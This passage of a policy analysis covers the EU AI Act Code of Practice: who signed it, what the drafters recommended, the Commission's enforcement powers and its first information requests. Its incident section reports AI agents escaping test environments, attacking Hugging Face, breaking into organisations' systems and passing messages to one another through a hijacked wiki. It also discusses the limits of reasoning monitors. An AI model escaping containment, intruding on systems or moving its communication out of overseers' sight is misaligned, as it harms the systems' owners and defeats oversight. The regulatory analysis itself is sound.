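In its general FAQ, the European Commission also accepted that signatories might need time to implement every measure, such as the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6. If a company fell short immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment. It would assume good faith and help the company catch up. The FAQ sets no end date for this leniency.

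Signatories can withdraw at any time, and signing the 2025 text doesn't commit them to later versions. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update. Fear of future changes therefore gave companies little reason to stay out in 2025.

For these reasons, signing carried little risk in the first year, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The list of signatories from five weeks after that date is better evidence that the large developers were willing to abide by the Code, because it still included all seven that had accepted the safety chapter.

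Two of them had also reaffirmed their support that summer. On 24 July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presented Google's signature on the code for AI-generated content as building on its signature of the general-purpose AI Code the year before. A week later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed the general-purpose AI Code again. OpenAI said its Frontier Governance Framework explained how its safety and security practices matched the Code, but added that rules had to remain "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

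### What a company must do without signing

Meta did not sign the code, but it has the same legal duties as Google, which did. So does any Chinese developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, so it must demonstrate compliance in those areas through "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's list of signatories.

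The European Commission says that a company using its own measures instead of the Code's has to report them to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. It could do this, for example, with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code.

A developer that has not signed might use only its own staff to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In a gap analysis, it would compare this practice with the Code's requirement for independent external evaluators and explain why its staff were just as likely to find a dangerous ability. It might argue that they had better access to the model and more experience with it. The AI Office could accept that argument or ask how the company had guarded against its own interest in an early release.

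A developer that refuses the Code can therefore still be measured against it. But the gap analysis is only one possible method, and the Act doesn't mention it. Meta could defend its approach using only the wording of Article 55, though it would probably have to answer more questions.

The Commission warns that companies that have not signed the Code may also receive more requests for access to their models, at any point in a model's life, so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations. They may also have to supply details of every modification. The stated reason is that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply. That is a sensible reason for closer inspection, but it also puts pressure on companies to sign, which Michael Kratsios complained about on behalf of the US government. The strength of that pressure depends on how many staff the AI Office has for such inspections.

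### Why the list became shorter

The number of full signatories rose from 26 to 28 after the first weeks, but by 1 August 2026 the European Commission listed 21. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories on 3 February 2026, which matches 28 full signatories plus xAI. A copy of the Commission's list from April still has 28 names, but its text may be older, because it doesn't mention the group of signatories that the AI Office set up in February.

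Eight names were no longer on the list of signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known developer of large models. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new.

The Commission did not explain the change on the list. The firms may have withdrawn because enforcement was about to begin and they saw no benefit in having the AI Office monitor them. Or the AI Office may have removed them after checking who was eligible, since the Code is open only to companies that provide a general-purpose model or might do so in future. The second explanation seems slightly more likely because it would account for eight small firms disappearing within six months while every large developer stayed. But the dates fit both explanations, and the firms may not all have left for the same reason.

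### How much of the frontier the Code covers

The eight departures probably made no difference to the safety chapter, which is meant for companies with the most advanced models. A provider that neither has nor plans such a model may sign the chapter voluntarily, but must then specify which of its models the measures will cover. The list doesn't show which small signatories have done so. Losing Google would affect the chapter more than losing those eight did, because Google is one of the few companies it was written for.

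A better measure is the share of frontier developers that have accepted the chapter, though this depends on which companies count as frontier developers. CSET's four examples of models with systemic risk in 2025 came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, all of which accepted the chapter. Farrell and Emborg cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above the compute threshold. If the seven large developers that accepted the chapter all had such a model, and no other signatory did, the share would be seven out of 11, or 64 per cent. The estimate is more than a year old, so the number of providers may have grown.

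Meta and the Chinese developers are the main companies missing from the signatories. The AI Act still applies to them, but they have not promised to assess the Code's four specified risks, bring in outside evaluators or follow its deadlines for reporting incidents. The AI Office can hold them only to the Act's general requirements.

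## How the chapter has been used since August 2025

The nine experts published a statement alongside the Code on 10 July 2025. They called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but also listed six things the Commission still had to do. The full statement is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts wrote the list before anyone knew how the Commission would use the Code, so it is a fair standard for judging what followed.

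### The drafters' six recommendations

| What the drafters asked for | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases | Partly met: the Commission has promised a review at least every two years |
| Duties that reach only about 5 to 15 providers | Unresolved: an estimate from August 2025 put 11 providers above the compute threshold, but the number of models above it is growing |
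| A dedicated channel for whistleblowers | Mostly met: the AI Office runs a Whistleblower Tool, though it is less clear what rights its users have |
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole Act | Not met on the figures published in 2026 |
| A technical foresight unit | Unclear: the AI Office has new scientific advisers, but they are not the in-house unit the experts described |
| More active engagement with other governments | Unclear: the Commission's president has proposed talks with developers |

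The Commission's review schedule matches the interval the experts suggested. The experts also wanted emergency updates to take effect immediately, but signatories aren't bound by a new version of the Code until they sign it.

The experts wrote that they had assumed all along that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission could respond by raising the threshold, letting companies contest the presumption more quickly, or adding tests based on capabilities.

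The experts also wanted the Commission to state that Article 55 applies only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That reading had helped to keep discrimination off the mandatory list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as something these providers must address. A threat to rights can be specific to frontier capabilities, so the notice doesn't contradict the experts, but it doesn't state the limit they asked for.

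Staffing is the easiest recommendation to check. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission added 38 people at the end of July 2026, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had about 80 people, fewer than the recommended 100.

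A later AFP report, published in The New Indian Express as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, puts the whole office at only around 125 people. That is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless AFP used an old number or counted differently. The office was too small by the experts' standard on any of these counts. The experts had also cared about who the staff were, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring fast.

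The Whistleblower Tool lets people who work with a provider report possible violations securely, and the AI Office promises to keep what they send confidential. The experts had also asked for anonymous communication, deadlines for a response, and clear rules on trade secrets and on when a whistleblower may go public. The Commission's August notice mentions none of these, although the tool's terms may cover some.

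The foresight unit was meant to fix a problem the experts saw during the drafting. AI Office staff moved from one urgent deadline to the next, so it was "nobody's job" to follow what was happening at the frontier. The office now has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. They can supply some of that knowledge, but a panel of outsiders who meet from time to time can't do the daily work of a unit. On international engagement, the experts wanted the AI Office to use what it learns from companies' reports in its work with other governments. AFP reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed something different, which was to hold talks with the main developers about pacing the technology.

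### What signatories changed

There is little public evidence that signing changed how a company manages risk. METR's template shows what a Framework written for the Code might contain, but not whether any developer has adopted it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' testing with the Code's rules dates from November 2025, three months after the duties began, and a single comparison can't separate new practices from old ones. A before-and-after study could start from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which matched companies' practices to the chapter's measures in the month the chapter came out.

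The clearest example of a new document is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, which covers both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It published the new framework ten months after agreeing to sign the Code and about two months before the Commission could issue fines. It may have done so because enforcement was approaching, because of the Californian law, or both.

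In its account of 31 July 2026, OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together help turn its principles into practical decisions on matters such as risk assessment, model reporting, security and incident response. Most of the safety practices it lists are ones it says it has followed "for years". It doesn't name any test, safeguard or launch that the Code changed. That fits what OpenAI said when it signed. The company may already have been doing most of what the chapter requires, or it may have described its existing work in the chapter's terms. Its Model Reports would help readers tell which, because OpenAI must explain in them how it reached each release decision.

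### Anthropic's pause pledge and the release rule

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and moved away from the Code in one respect. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The release rule in Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that exceeds the company's own limit for cyber offence in testing, and a rival is a few weeks from launching an equally capable model. Anthropic's revised policy would apparently let it go ahead, but as a signatory to the Code it could do so only if it had determined that the model's risks were acceptable.

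Anthropic might reconcile the two by arguing that its own release would add little danger because the rival's model would soon be available anyway. The chapter leaves some room for this argument, since each company writes its own criteria and may add factors to its capability tiers. But the AI Office would have good grounds to reject it. A rival's launch date doesn't change what Anthropic's model can do, and if two developers could each cite the other's planned release, both could release models that neither considered safe.

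Dropping the pledge did not in itself break the Code. The chapter requires a full assessment only before release, and a company that drops a promise to pause training can still refuse to release a dangerous model. Anthropic may also keep separate documents for its own policy and for the AI Office, as OpenAI does. If its Framework relied on the deleted pledge, Anthropic had to explain the change to the AI Office, but outsiders have no right to see that explanation.

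The episode shows why it mattered that the chapter turned voluntary policies into promises to a regulator. Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone, but seven months later it was still on the Commission's list of full signatories. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later quoted Virkkunen bluntly stating the idea behind the release rule, that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

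### Supervision before the Commission had powers

During the first year, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. According to the European Commission, the office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and "are implementing" it.

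An AI Office official gave a less flattering account, reported by Bertuzzi (2026) on 24 March, saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information. The official's only published example was the summary of training data required by Article 53, so the complaint may not have been about safety reports. Even so, a company that holds back a summary meant for publication is unlikely to volunteer a damaging test result, and the chapter depends on large developers telling the regulator things it can't find out for itself.

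The AI Office also set up the Signatory Taskforce in February 2026 for signatories to discuss how to apply the Code. In March the group discussed risk forecasts and harmful manipulation. No single company can easily supply what the chapter calls for on either subject.

A company has to estimate in its Framework when its models will pass the next risk tier, and Measure 1.1 lets companies use joint forecasts. Joint forecasting could prevent one developer from planning for a dangerous cyber capability next spring while a similar rival plans for it in three years. It could also encourage companies to agree on the date that is most comfortable for them. Harmful manipulation is probably the hardest of the four specified risks to test. A company can count how many simulated networks its model breaks into, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the model could distort the beliefs of a large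 population.

A developer that refused to sign, as Meta did, gives up a say in these discussions. If signatories and the AI Office agree on what a reasonable forecast looks like, the office may compare Meta's methods with a standard Meta had no part in setting.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission presented the start of enforcement as a modest change, saying that dialogue would remain its "first tool of choice" and that it would use its new powers when dialogue was not enough. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and civil society groups pushed for a firmer approach, urging the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years, and wanted the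 AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

The detailed rules for using these powers are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They go well beyond the access that the Code gives outside evaluators:

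- **Access to the model:** the Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have.
- **Secrecy of the tests:** it can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing, where this is needed to protect the evaluation.
- **Independence of experts:** before it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months.
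- **Urgent measures:** if there is a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, provided there is initial evidence of an infringement.

The last power partly makes up for the AI Office's lack of a veto over releases under the chapter. If an early version of the report revealed a serious failure, the Commission could act without waiting for a long investigation.

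It is unclear whether the AI Office can use its testing powers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluating agents. The law can't guarantee access to an American model. AFP reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

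### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more credible, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Mondaq probably used the date of the announcement, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* notes that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

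One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published a summary of their data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. AFP counts more than 30 recipients in all, while Mondaq gives that number for the copyright set alone.

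The AI Office asked about external evaluations in its first formal letters on safety, even though the Act doesn't explicitly require outside testing and developers had spent months trying to make it optional in the Code. This is fairly good evidence for Martin Ebers's prediction that the Code would shape how the Commission enforces the Act.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. EU regulators often distinguish a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a request by formal decision, which it must answer. Mondaq explains that this distinction applies to the AI Office's requests about certain AI systems, but calls requests for information in general "legally binding".

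Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for ignoring a request for information or documents made under Article 91. Virkkunen had also told Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" in August 2026. The August letters were therefore binding if they relied on Article 91, the power Mondaq describes for these providers. The letters are not public, so the only doubt is whether they cited that article.

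Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* makes a smaller error, putting the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1 per cent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 of the AI Act sets it at 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the main duties. A large developer would therefore not reduce its maximum fine by staying silent about a breach.

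### The incidents of summer 2026

By the time the letters went out, the AI Office had a concrete reason to ask about security. In mid-July an OpenAI agent left its closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September Google reported something similar. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Gemini model guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

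All three companies had signed the safety chapter, which requires them to report serious incidents and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Incident | What the public knows about reports to the EU |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI filed an incident report on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI agent attacks Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI told the Commission before the incident became public; accounts differ on whether this was a formal report |
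| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, disclosed in July 2026 | Anthropic told the Commission before the incidents became public |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, disclosed in September 2026 | Not known |

The German wiki incident is the only case with a confirmed filing. OpenAI's agents had used the site to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that a report existed but would not say when it had arrived. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do, which may have been a hint that OpenAI's report was not precise enough. The filing date alone would not show whether OpenAI was late, because the Code's deadline runs from the day a company learns that its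 model was involved.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack informally or in a formal notification under the AI Act. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official says that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" and that it might follow up "more formally", which sounds like an informal briefing. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* calls the briefings voluntary, but that word isn't in the official's quoted remarks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, however, links to an earlier Euractiv story whose web address describes OpenAI as having notified the EU "under AI Act". OpenAI may have done both, calling first and filing a formal report later. There is evidence only of a briefing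 from Anthropic.

### Whether the law covered the tests

Companies may not have had a legal duty to report these incidents. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, similarly warned that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees. Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

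Article 2(8) contains no such condition, so the Commission has to base its reading on something else. The best candidate is Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. The Commission could also argue that the exemption covers testing a model on a practice network but not what the model does outside it. Once the model is inside someone else's servers, its activity is hard to describe as testing, and the owner of the servers never agreed to take part. The exemption's wording supports this argument a little, because it doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", although lawmakers were probably thinking of planned trials.

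Küsters's reading is closer to the plain words, and a court might well prefer it. Even on that reading, the exemption applies only before a model is on the market, so a company testing a model it already sold could not rely on it.

Signatories promised more than this narrow reading of the Act would require. The chapter's opening principles cover the whole life of a model, including development before release, and state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If Küsters is right, a signatory that did not report an escape during testing would break its commitment without risking a fine.

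The incidents also exposed a weakness in the chapter. Its strongest checks (the full risk assessment, the outside evaluators and the Model Report) come just before release, but the damage in these incidents happened earlier, while developers were testing the models. The security commitment does apply during testing, and it requires protection against a model that tries to escape. A breach of the test environment is a strong reason to ask what safeguards the company had, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the commitment, since good safeguards can fail.

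Küsters adds a warning about monitoring a model's written reasoning, one of the main tools for catching such behaviour. A person reading one transcript may easily see that the model is planning an attack, but a company with millions of transcripts needs a system that detects the plan in time to stop the attack.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August letters on safety covered the same subjects, so she was probably describing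 those letters and not a second round.

### What remains confidential

Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can yet say whether the chapter made any model safer. The most useful evidence would be a Model Report that records a delayed launch, a stronger safeguard or a disagreement with an outside evaluator, but signatories send those reports to the AI Office in confidence, as they do their full Frameworks, incident reports and answers to the August requests. Regnier told AFP that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but declined to give details.

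Formal proceedings would reveal only some of this. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company could then see the evidence cited against it, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts could see most of the rest under strict terms. The implementing regulation gives the public no such access. A case might also end without a finding that the company broke the law, because the Commission can accept the company's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and take no further action.
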